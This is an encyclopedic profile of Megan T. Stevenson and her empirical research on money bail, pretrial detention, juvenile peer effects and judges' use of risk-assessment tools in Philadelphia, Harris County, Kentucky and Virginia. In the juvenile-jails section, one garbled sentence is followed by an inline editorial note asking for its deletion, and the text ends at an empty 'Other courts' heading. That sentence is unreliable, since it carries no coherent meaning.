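# Megan T. Stevenson: economist and law professor studying criminal justice

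## Training, posts and collaborators

Megan T. Stevenson is an economist and a professor at the University of Virginia School of Law. She studies American criminal courts, mostly using large sets of court records, and is best known for papers on money bail in Philadelphia and Houston and for evaluations of how judges in Kentucky and Virginia used statistical risk scores. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Megan T. Stevenson* lists her fields as bail, algorithmic risk assessment, misdemeanors (lesser offenses, which usually carry at most a year in jail), sentencing and juvenile justice.

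Stevenson has a Ph.D. but not a J.D., the professional degree that most American law professors have, as Deskins noted in *Empirically Speaking*, a 2020 interview for the law school's student newspaper. Law schools hire economists because many legal arguments depend on claims about how a rule affects people, and reading past cases will not settle those claims. Judges also use such research. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's report on hiring her, a federal appeals court cited two of her papers in 2018 when it ruled against the misdemeanor bail system of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

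Stevenson advised the law students who interviewed her to learn statistics. She gave the example of a community that normally has one murder a year per 100,000 people and then has two. Someone could truthfully say that the murder rate had doubled, though it would still be very low and the increase might be due to chance. She teaches criminal law and a course on statistics for lawyers. By early 2023, economics journals had published or accepted five of her papers, and law reviews had published or accepted nine.

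Stevenson earned all three of her degrees at the University of California, Berkeley: a B.A. in interdisciplinary studies in 2009, then an M.S. in 2011 and a Ph.D. in 2016, both in agricultural and resource economics. Berkeley runs that program separately from general economics, but its students learn much the same statistical methods. In 2012 she and Larry Karp wrote a working paper for the World Bank on green industrial policy. She had shifted to research on crime by the 2013–14 academic year, when she presented at a workshop on the subject at University College London.

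From 2015 to 2017 she was a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania Law School's Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice, starting before the formal date of her doctorate. Her first bail papers date from those years. She later said she chose the topic because bail seemed "so problematic in so many ways." She was an assistant professor at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School from 2017 to 2020, and moved to the University of Virginia in August 2020 as an associate professor of law. In 2021 she added a courtesy post in economics, a secondary affiliation alongside her main post in the law school. Her present title is Professor of Law, according to the University of Virginia's *Megan Stevenson*.

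### Bail, detention and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate usually decides within a day or two what happens to the accused while the case is pending. Bail is the set of conditions, often a sum of money, on which the court releases that person before trial. Defendants who pay the full sum get it back if they come to court. In states that allow bail bondsmen, defendants who can't raise the sum may pay one a nonrefundable fee to guarantee it.

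Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail before the court has decided the case. Sometimes a judge orders it outright. Often, though, the judge sets an amount, the defendant doesn't have it, and the defendant stays in jail. In Stevenson's view the hearing at which a judge sets an unaffordable amount, which may last about a minute, is "effectively a pretrial detention order," without the care that one would expect of such an order. The numbers are large: Arnold Ventures, in *Criminal Justice*, puts the count of unconvicted people in American jails at 465,000. (Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy that funds research on crime and courts, including some of Stevenson's.)

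Courts worry mainly that people released before trial will miss a required court date, known as failure to appear, or commit a new crime. *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2018) described reformers as wanting less detention, smaller racial and economic disparities, better court attendance and less pretrial crime. Those aims may conflict. People in jail can't miss court or commit crimes in the community, so releasing more of them could plausibly raise both rates, and the size of any increase matters a lot.

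A risk assessment is a statistical tool meant to help judges decide whom to release by scoring how likely a person is to be arrested again or miss court. Its designers typically search thousands of old cases for recorded facts associated with those outcomes, such as youth, earlier convictions or past missed court dates, and assign points to each. In a new case, court staff add up the defendant's points and give the judge the total, or a band such as low, moderate or high, sometimes with a recommendation. The judge normally keeps judicial discretion, the freedom to depart from that recommendation. This discretion is important to Stevenson's research because a tool can predict fairly well and still change very little if judges overrule it.

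Judges also see risk scores at sentencing, where the concern is recidivism. This means new offending after an earlier case, and researchers usually measure it by rearrest or reconviction. On the legal podcast Ipse Dixit, in *Megan Stevenson on Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, Stevenson tied this use to incapacitation, the idea that prison prevents crime by keeping a person off the streets. If that is the purpose of a sentence, it makes sense to reserve prison beds for the people most likely to offend again, and risk scores are meant to identify them. But the scores don't establish how much risk is enough to justify prison. On another podcast, Common Law, in *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, Stevenson complained that nobody had thought carefully about what amount of risk, or what type of harm, would justify taking away a person's freedom.

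### Natural experiments and the juvenile jails study

Judges tend to detain the people who worry them most, so the people they detain differ from those they release even before anyone is jailed. Comparing the two groups is therefore not enough to show what jail does to people. The cleanest solution is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group by lottery. Courts are understandably reluctant to jail people at random, so economists look for a natural experiment, a real event or rule that sorts similar people into different treatments almost by chance, and compare their outcomes.

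In *Breaking Bad* (2017), an early paper on juvenile jails, Stevenson asked whether young people in custody make one another more likely to commit crimes after release. Officials don't place youths at random. If they send the most serious offenders to the same facility, those youths will have the worst companions and the worst records afterwards, even if nobody influences anybody. So she compared youths held in the same facility at different times. The groups were small and their membership kept changing, so one boy might serve his time among several very aggressive peers while a similar boy, some months later, was held with a calmer group. Neither had any say in this. A consistent difference in their later offending can then count as an effect of their peers.

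An earlier Florida study, *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, had made the same comparison among over 8,000 young people in 169 facilities and reported strong peer effects for burglary and petty larceny, among other offenses. Stevenson added tests of three possible explanations for peer effects. Youths might teach one another criminal skills, they might form networks that last after release, or they might pick up attitudes and traits such as aggression, which she called social contagion.

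Her evidence fitted contagion best. Youths who served time alongside peers from unstable homes with high levels of aggression committed more crime after release, and their own attitudes and behavior became more crime-oriented. The effect remained when she controlled for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership, which counts against the idea that peers were teaching criminal skills. It also appeared in places where the youths were unlikely to meet again, where lasting networks would poorly explain it. In the earlier working-paper version, Stevenson found signs of networks in alternative schools for delinquent youth, where peers with long records or gang ties influenced later crime only if they lived in the same city. She also reported that boys were especially open to bad influence, while girls responded more to the good influence of lower-risk peers.

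The finding that peers matter seems to me-too-neat comparisons what a fair coin is to a loaded one.

*(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.)*

The evidence that peers matter is stronger than the evidence on how they matter. Chance changes in who is held in a facility can show whether the mix of peers as a whole has an effect, but a group with more youths from unstable homes may differ from other groups in other ways. Criminal experience is also only a proxy for skill. Contagion remains the best of the three explanations, but it is not proven.

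A natural experiment needs checking because the sorting may be less random than it looks, but the obvious check is misleading here. If a facility holds ten youths, five of them high-risk, each high-risk youth has four high-risk peers out of nine and each low-risk youth has five, because no one counts as their own peer. Even randomly formed groups will therefore seem to pair high-risk youths with lower-risk peers. Stevenson devised a "split sample" technique to avoid this problem, and found no sign that youths of similar criminal propensity clustered together once she had accounted for the facility and the time of release. Most of her bail research relies on the same kind of reasoning, using a magistrate's shift or a policy change instead of the changing cohort.

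### Collaborators

Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is Stevenson's main collaborator on bail and misdemeanor research. They have written about the number of misdemeanor cases in the country, the consequences of detention in Harris County (with the economist Paul Heaton), and how much risk could justify jailing someone before trial.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores at sentencing in Virginia, and their study was already in draft in 2019. That year Doleac, who was teaching at Texas A&M University, interviewed Stevenson for *Megan Stevenson*, an episode of Probable Causation, Doleac's podcast on the economics of crime. Doleac has since become executive vice president for criminal justice at Arnold Ventures, one of Stevenson's funders.

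Stevenson and Aurélie Ouss, an economist who teaches criminology at the University of Pennsylvania, studied bail reform in Philadelphia, where the district attorney's office stopped asking for money bail in many lower-level cases. Stevenson, Ouss, Mayson and Lindsay Graef also wrote a paper on failures to appear in court.

Stevenson has worked on risk scores with two other collaborators. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wrote with her about youth, which raises a person's risk score but may make them less blameworthy. Robynn Cox, an economist who studies the effects of incarceration, is her co-author on a history of risk assessment.

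### Prizes and grants

Stevenson won the 2019 Oliver E. Williamson Prize for *Distortion of Justice*, a paper on what happens to the cases of people who can't pay bail. The prize goes to the best article that the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization* published in the preceding three years. Her Kentucky study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, won an award in the Federalist Society's Young Legal Scholars competition in 2017.

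In 2023, Stevenson became the first winner of the Donald M. Ephraim Prize, a $30,000 award that recognizes an early-career scholar's body of work in law and economics. The selection committee cited her research on criminal justice and her support for colleagues, including the online workshops she helped found during the pandemic, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Inaugural Donald M. Ephraim Prize in Law and Economics*. In 2024, the University of Virginia gave her its Shannon Fellowship for mid-career faculty.

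Her recent grants fund research on prison and its long-run effects. In 2022 Arnold Ventures awarded $205,789 for a study of how incarceration affects people's later economic lives. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the outcomes include earnings, employment, evictions and access to credit, and poor conditions in Virginia's prisons prompted the project. The study uses a regression discontinuity, a natural experiment that compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it, because the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike.

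A further grant followed in 2025, when Arnold Ventures awarded $294,300 to Yale University for Stevenson, Ouss, Winnie van Dijk and John Eric Humphries to study how incarceration affects families and households in Virginia through 2029 (*Grants Announcement*, 2025). The team will again use cutoffs, along with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group.

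## Studies of bail and pretrial detention

Between 2006 and 2013, Philadelphia's courts convicted 49% of the defendants who spent more than three days in jail after a bail hearing, and 49% of those who got out sooner. These equal rates don't show that pretrial detention has no effect on convictions, because the two groups were very different. Detained defendants averaged 6.3 earlier cases, against 3.9 for the others, and were twice as likely to face a felony charge. Researchers can adjust for whatever the court records contain, but magistrates also read the arrest report and hear arguments, and some of what they learn is never recorded in a database.

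### Philadelphia's bail magistrates

In *Distortion of Justice* (2018), Stevenson got around this problem by using the magistrates' work schedule. Six magistrates cover the city around the clock. Each works five days on one shift, takes five days off and then moves to the next shift, so over time they all get a similar share of nights and weekends. Defendants see whoever is on duty when their paperwork is ready, on average 17 hours after arrest, and can't wait for a more lenient magistrate, so their assignment is close to random. The magistrates differ widely in how often they set bail that people can afford.

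Suppose a strict magistrate and a lenient one each see 1,000 defendants. The strict magistrate's bail amounts leave 500 people in jail, and the lenient magistrate's leave 300. Other judges later convict 510 of the strict magistrate's defendants and 490 of the lenient one's. If the two groups of defendants were alike, the 20 extra convictions must come from the 200 extra detentions. Detention therefore raised the chance of conviction by 20/200, or 10 percentage points, for people whose freedom depended on which magistrate they saw. The calculation does not measure the effect of detention on people whom both magistrates would have jailed or both would have released.

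This reasoning requires that magistrates affect a case only through detention. That is plausible in Philadelphia, where the hearing lasts a minute or two and the magistrate has no further role in the case. Magistrates also decide who qualifies for a public defender, but Stevenson found no relationship between a magistrate's leniency and whether defendants had one.

The reasoning also requires a strict magistrate to be strict with every kind of defendant, but Stevenson found that this was not always true. The magistrate who was most lenient overall was the strictest in robbery cases. In four of the 17 most common offense categories, defendants were more likely to stay in jail if they drew the most lenient magistrate overall than if they drew the strictest overall. If detention affects outcomes more in robbery cases than in drunk-driving cases, for example, using a single leniency score for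 each magistrate can distort the estimate or even reverse its sign. Stevenson therefore let each magistrate's leniency vary with the offense, the defendant's criminal history, race and gender, and over time.

She applied the method to 331,971 cases, counting a person as detained if they stayed in jail more than three days after the hearing.

| Outcome | Average over all cases | Estimated effect of detention |
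|---|---|---|
| Convicted of at least one charge | 49% | +6.2 percentage points (a 13% increase) |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 26% | +4.7 percentage points (18%) |
| Maximum sentence of incarceration, counting none as zero | 292 days | +124 days (42%) |
| Court fees, excluding bail | $312 | +$129 (41%) |

Most of the extra convictions came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. The estimate for pleas is the least certain of the four, since it is statistically significant only by a loose standard, and not even by that standard under one alternative calculation. Part of the increase in sentences is the time that people had already spent in jail, which courts may count as punishment. Excluding that time, the maximum sentence still rose by 92 days.

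Detained defendants owed less in court fees on average than released ones, perhaps because courts can waive fees for the poor, but the natural experiment showed that detention increased fees. Stevenson suggested that money bail may work as a poverty trap. More than half of Philadelphia's detainees could have left jail by paying a deposit of $1,000 or less, and those who couldn't find the money tended to end up owing the courts more as a result. Five years later, 82% of the defendants charged court fees were still in debt.

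The size of the effect on convictions is still open to dispute. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang studied much the same Philadelphia cases and estimated an effect of about 15 percentage points, more than twice Stevenson's estimate. They used one leniency score per magistrate, and Stevenson got a similar figure when she did the same. They argued that any bias from inconsistent magistrates was probably small. Stevenson replied that her estimate had shrunk by about two-thirds once she allowed for the inconsistency, which suggests that the bias was not small. It seems reasonable to be confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size.

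### Misdemeanors in Harris County

The pressure to plead guilty should be strongest in minor cases, where the wait in jail for trial may be longer than any likely sentence. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied such cases in Harris County. Their data covered more than 380,000 misdemeanor cases from 2008 to 2013, according to *Findings from Harris County* (Sawyer and Widra, 2017).

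The main analysis compared detained defendants with released defendants who had closely matching recorded characteristics, including bail amount. If two people with similar records face the same charge and the same $500 bail, and only one pays, they may differ mainly in how much money they have. Controlling for fewer characteristics, as earlier research did, made detention look more harmful than it was.

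Defendants who can't raise $500 may still differ in other ways from those who can, so the team added a natural experiment based on timing. People who entered the system on a Thursday were more likely to make bail than people who entered on a Tuesday, presumably because relatives find it easier to bring money as the weekend approaches. If the Thursday defendants also plead guilty less often, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in detention is the likely reason.

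Heaton and colleagues found that detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than comparable released defendants and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence. Their jail sentences were more than twice as long on average. The comparison by timing showed effects in the same direction. But as Stevenson acknowledged, it is a weaker natural experiment than Philadelphia's rota, because Tuesday and Thursday cases may differ in other ways that affect convictions.

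Stevenson explained the result to the University of Virginia School of Law by describing the offer prosecutors make to people in jail: "if you plead guilty you can go home, people will take it." Some of those people may be innocent, so the paper warns of wrongful convictions. The court records can't show how many were innocent, because a guilty person may also escape conviction if the case drags on and witnesses drop out.

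Detained defendants were also more likely to face new charges later, which complicates the public safety argument for detention. The team estimated that releasing Harris County's lowest-risk detainees on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, would have prevented 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanors over the following eighteen months.

### The Harris County lawsuit

While this research was under way, Maranda ODonnell and other people arrested for misdemeanors sued Harris County over its bail system. The trial court found that hearings often lasted seconds and that officials told arrestees not to speak. About 90% of the time, hearing officers required arrestees to pay the amount on a preset schedule before release. They rejected 66% of the county pretrial staff's recommendations for release on a personal bond.

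The county appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), Judge Edith Brown Clement agreed with the trial court that the system violated due process because officials imposed bail almost automatically, without considering the individual. She also agreed that it violated equal protection because poorer defendants stayed in jail when wealthier but otherwise identical defendants went home.

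As part of the equal protection argument, the judges asked whether secured bail, which a person must pay before release, served the county's legitimate interest in getting people to court and preventing crime. Clement cited the Harris County study as evidence that such bail might increase crime. The court also cited one other paper by Stevenson, *Distortion of Justice*, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

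But Clement's opinion held that the trial court had gone too far by, in effect, forbidding secured bail for misdemeanor defendants who couldn't afford it. The Constitution required notice, a chance to present evidence within 48 hours of arrest, and a reasoned decision by an impartial official. An official who followed those steps could still set bail that a poor person was unable to pay. The appeals court sent the order back for revision and later stayed parts of the revised version for repeating the mistake, according to Justia's summary of the later ruling, *O'Donnell v. Harris County* (2018).

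The Harris County study measured the effects of staying in jail, so it did not test the traditional argument for money bail, which is that people who are released behave better when they have money at stake. Experts on both sides of the case agreed that the county lacked adequate data to test that argument.

### Does money bail deter misconduct?

A policy change in Philadelphia made a test possible. On February 21, 2018, the new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that prosecutors would stop asking for money bail when the main charge was one of 25 lesser offenses, including some felonies. The policy applied to nearly two-thirds of the city's cases. Magistrates could still set bail.

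In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2023), Ouss and Stevenson compared eligible cases before and after the announcement, using ineligible cases to remove any trend that affected both. Their sample had 22,589 cases. Magistrates had been releasing about half of eligible defendants with no conditions except a promise to return. The policy raised that share by 11 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the share who stayed in jail. Most of those who benefited would otherwise have got out by paying a deposit of $500 or less or by accepting supervision.

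Nearly the same people went free as before, but under lighter conditions. This disappointed reformers, who had hoped to reduce the number of people in jail, but it was useful for research because any change in behavior should reflect the lighter conditions rather than an increase in the number of people released.

Failures to appear fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to ineligible cases, from a starting rate of about 25%. New charges within six months fell by 1.9 points from about 17%. Ouss and Stevenson found no evidence that money bail deters either kind of misconduct.

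The study's null result rules out a large deterrent effect but not a modest one. Across all eligible defendants, the data exclude an increase in failures to appear of more than about one percentage point. But the policy changed conditions for only about one eligible defendant in nine, and among those people the data are consistent with an increase of up to about nine points. An alternative estimate that uses the especially strong response of one magistrate lowers that bound to about four points.

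For offenses where money bail fell and supervision did not, Ouss and Stevenson report a bound of only one or two points. But the estimate for that group is a 19-point drop in missed court dates, with a standard error of 10 points. An estimate that far below zero can produce a low bound even when it is imprecise.

The main analysis rules out any increase in new charges, but the evidence as a whole is a little less settled. One check, limited to eligible cases just before and after the announcement, shows an increase of 4.2 points, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two other checks, which use different comparison groups, agree with the main result.

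One possible reason money makes so little difference is that missing court is already a crime that can lead to an arrest warrant, so a few hundred dollars may add little to the threat. Some people also miss court because they forget or because their lives are chaotic. Ouss and Stevenson pointed to an experiment in which text-message reminders cut missed court dates by 21%. They also suggested that magistrates may set unnecessary bail because the public blames them when a released person commits a terrible crime, while nobody can identify the detainees who would have behaved well if released.

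The findings apply to low bail. They don't show what would happen if courts dropped high bail in serious cases, where its main effect is often to keep people in jail. Magistrates could apparently have released somewhat more of the eligible defendants unconditionally without increasing misconduct. The strictest magistrate raised unconditional releases by 30 percentage points with no detectable increase, although estimates for single magistrates are imprecise.

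### Measuring who benefits from a reform

Whether Black and white defendants benefited equally from the Philadelphia policy depends on the measure. Ouss and Stevenson illustrated this with an invented example. Before a reform, 90 of 100 white defendants and 10 of 100 Black defendants get unconditional release. The reform adds 10 people from each group.

The two groups gained equally in percentage points. In relative terms, Black defendants gained far more, because the number released doubled, while the number of white defendants released rose by only a ninth. But of the 100 defendants still waiting for release when the reform began, 90 were Black and 10 were white. If officials had chosen 20 of them without regard to race, they would have picked about 18 Black defendants and 2 white ones. Instead, they released all 10 of the white defendants and only 10 of the 90 Black defendants.

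The real figures show a milder version of the same conflict. Unconditional release rose by 13 points for Black defendants, from 44%, and by 8 points for white defendants, from 68%. By that measure, the policy narrowed the gap. But the Black share of eligible defendants who still faced money bail or supervision rose from 54% to 59%. As a proportion of those who had not been getting unconditional release, the gains were nearly equal, at about 23% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants.

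Ouss and Stevenson returned to the choice of measure in a 2025 paper on how researchers compare a policy's impact across groups. The measures give different results because they suit different questions. Researchers should compare release rates before and after a reform to learn whether it reduced inequality in those rates, but if they suspect officials of favoritism, they should look at whom the officials picked from the people still eligible to benefit.

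### How much risk justifies detention

Many places that are giving up money bail have turned to risk assessments to identify dangerous people, but these assessments don't determine how much risk justifies detention. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to answer that question from existing legal principles. Courts allow preventive detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. They took this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They argued that the harm to the detainee must count in full because the state may not punish people before conviction.

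The harms of jail and crime are difficult to compare. Researchers often convert them to dollars by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same injury. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare jail and crime directly. They asked whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary, and how much time in jail would be as bad as a given crime. Respondents had to imagine themselves in both positions, which Stevenson and Mayson connect to the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

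The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class. People who had been to jail or been victims of crime also gave similar answers, which partly addresses the concern that most respondents were guessing about experiences they had never had.

On these values, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, at least one crime as bad as a serious assault. No available tool can identify people that dangerous. In studies of COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offense that would have led to an arrest. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention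 to prevent crime is almost never justified on cost-benefit grounds.

One objection to this calculation is that rearrest undercounts crime, since many offenses never lead to an arrest. If police made an arrest for only one violent offense in four, the number of people jailed per offense prevented would fall from 40 to 10, still far more than one. People answering a hypothetical survey may also exaggerate how much they dread jail. A harder problem is that a few of the crimes prevented would be killings, and a comparison based on assault gives those too little weight. The calculation also leaves out the costs of crime and jail to families, neighborhoods and public budgets, on the view that these fall on both sides, and it does not cover detention to stop people from fleeing.

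The objection that Stevenson and Mayson found most difficult is a moral one, that many people would give less weight to an arrested person's suffering than to a crime victim's. They replied that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and suspected that courts already do this without admitting it. But they conceded that when an arrested person has credibly threatened somebody, it can seem unjust to weigh the two people's welfare equally, and they left that conflict unresolved.

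## Studies of risk assessment tools in use by judges

By the late 2010s, many bail reformers were proposing to replace money bail with risk scores. California passed such a law in August 2018, but voters rejected it two years later. *The Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018) reported that at least 28 states were also using risk scores at sentencing.

In 2016, Stevenson and Doleac published *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. The news organization ProPublica had reported that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. It had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Doleac and Stevenson replied that a group with a higher reoffending rate will have more of these false positives even if the score is unbiased.

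Two racial groups can have different false-positive rates even when a risk label implies the same chance of reoffending in both. Suppose 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low-risk, whatever their race. In one group of 100 people, 50 are labeled high-risk. Twenty of them don't reoffend, and neither do 40 of the other 50, so 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend were labeled high-risk, a false-positive rate of 33%. In another group of 100, only 20 are labeled high-risk. Eight of them don't reoffend, and neither do 64 of the other 80, so the rate is 8 out of 72, or 11%.

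This rebuts the charge that the score misstates Black defendants' risk. But harmless people in the first group are still three times as likely to be mislabeled, which may be objectionable in itself. Doleac and Stevenson also acknowledged that scores could carry over bias from policing, because past arrests are among the inputs.

They thought the more important question was whether scores make racial disparities larger or smaller than they would be if judges decided on their own. They proposed an experiment that would randomly assign some judges to use scores and leave others to work as before. Stevenson's later studies also examine what changes in court once judges receive a score, which is a separate question from the score's accuracy, but they do so without such an experiment.

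### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky had used some form of risk assessment in bail decisions since the 1970s, but not consistently. In 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in its jails and prisons, the state made the assessment mandatory. The law also made immediate release without any upfront payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could overrule it.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law took effect. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, and Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

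The effect on detention was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac reported that the share of defendants with low or moderate scores who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have reached 100% if judges had always followed the default, so the actual rise was about a ninth of what was possible. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform. The gap between this 4-point rise and the 13-point rise suggests that most of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid to get out, much as in Philadelphia.

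Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37%, overruling the default of release without money bail for the other 63%.

Stevenson also did not find the improvement in public safety that advocates of risk assessment had hoped for. Missed court dates became more common, and rearrests before trial did not fall. Racial disparities in release widened statewide, largely because judges in some regions used the tool more than judges in others. If judges in mostly white counties follow the default more often, white defendants benefit more across the state, even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

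The law covered the whole state at once, so there were no unaffected Kentucky courts for comparison. That matters little for the initial jump, which came just as the law took effect, but more for the slow decline afterwards, because other things, such as the mix of people police arrested, could also have changed over several years.

### Virginia's sentencing tools

A stronger test was possible in Virginia because its tools applied to only some felony cases. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and the state's sentencing commission built a tool to identify them. Courts began using it statewide in July 2002.

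The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total falls below a cutoff, they tick a box on the judge's cover sheet recommending "alternative punishment." This means probation or a similar penalty, or a shorter stay in jail for someone facing prison.

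A separate tool for sex offenses, in use since July 2001, can only make the guidelines harsher. Scores above its three cutoffs raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so a top of 10 years becomes 15, 20 or 40 years.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) begins with a regression discontinuity. Nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were similar in age, race and criminal record, so there was no sign that officials had adjusted scores to move favored defendants below the cutoff.

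Judges paid attention to the ticked box, but the gap at the cutoff could have opened because they became more lenient below it, harsher above it, or both. So Stevenson and Doleac also used difference-in-differences, with ineligible cases as the comparison group. They found no net effect on the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. The tool could only recommend leniency, so judges must have become harsher toward defendants without the tick, enough to offset the gains of those with it.

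Shifting prison time from low scorers to high scorers should still have reduced crime if judges learned something new from the scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In the 2019 version, the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) gives a later estimate of a 0.8-point rise, from a starting rate of 19%, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a fall of up to about 0.2 points, or about one point with a different comparison group, so any benefit on this measure was probably small.

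The tool's influence faded, as it had in Kentucky. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but only 35–40% by the 2010s.

### Political cover

As expected, defendants just above the sex-offense tool's first cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But for people convicted of rape, the average sentence fell by about 24% after the tool was introduced, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points.

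Stevenson and Doleac suspected that a low score gives judges political cover. If a judge is lenient and the defendant commits another crime, the judge can point to the score as a second opinion. They called this the "Willie Horton hypothesis," after a man whose crimes featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Several judges suggested a similar explanation in interviews. The other obvious explanation is that judges learned these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, but the tool only ranks defendants against one another and gives no reoffending rates.

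*The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, a separate paper by the two economists, reports that sentences for sexual assault instead rose sharply. In those cases, the score also affected the guidelines sentence, which may partly explain the increase.

The economist Alex Albright found more direct evidence for political cover by studying bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the predictions. The same distinction matters for the Kentucky results, because the 2011 law both required judges to consider a score and set out how they should respond to it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

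### Where judges departed from the advice

Virginia judges diverted only 44% of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended diversion, and 16% of the others. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors also had a large influence on these decisions. Among people with the same score and the same guidelines sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. They also favored women and the unemployed.

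Young people score as high-risk, so leniency toward them works against the tool's purpose. Stevenson and Doleac doubted that judges were simply bad at predicting risk, since American courts have long treated the young as less blameworthy. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12%, relative to older defendants.

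This complicates an influential 2018 estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, and could also reduce racial disparities. Their simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm, but in real courts the judge still decides. Some apparent errors in such comparisons may be deliberate choices, and a judge who spares a 19-year-old despite knowing the risk will not decide differently because of a better prediction.

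The argument is more convincing for sentencing, where blame is a proper consideration, than for bail, where the main justification for jail is prevention. Stevenson and Doleac expect bail judges to be reluctant to jail young people too, but the Virginia data can't show that.

Prison apparently did not cancel out the benefits by causing crime. People just above the cutoff, who spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

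A more serious possibility is that the tool predicted poorly. When one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the Virginia tool gives the higher score to the one who reoffended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with more information, and it reached only 59%. So the tool predicted about as well as the records allowed, though not very well, and judges may already have known much of the information it provided.

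Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, though Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who responded most to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score if the defendant was white. Stevenson and Doleac called this a red flag but would not generalize from it, because these judges may have differed from the rest in other ways.

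### Simulating strict adherence

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, nearly four times the actual increase. For Black defendants, the relative rise would have been 3.7 points, but it was smaller and not statistically significant when the simulation assumed that low-risk defendants facing prison got short jail terms instead of going free.

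The effect on overall incarceration depends on how "following the tool" is defined, because the tool makes no recommendation for people above the cutoff. The appendix reports the effect under four definitions, all starting from an incarceration rate of 76%.

| Low-risk defendants get | Everyone else gets | Change in incarceration rate | Approximate change in sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Their actual sentence | −19 points | −40% |
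| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison | Their actual sentence | −7 points | −12% |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison | The average for their score and guidelines sentence | +5 points | −20% |
| No jail or prison | The average for their score and guidelines sentence | −7 points | −51% |

Sentences get shorter in all four, but incarceration rises in one. This is probably because giving every high-risk defendant the average sentence incarcerates all of them, including those whom judges had not sent to jail or prison.

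The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), gives these simulations more weight. Its abstract presents less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence and longer sentences for young people as a drawback. The 2019 abstract focused on the harm to young people and a possible slight increase in racial disparities. In both versions, the main conclusion is that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

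### Other courts

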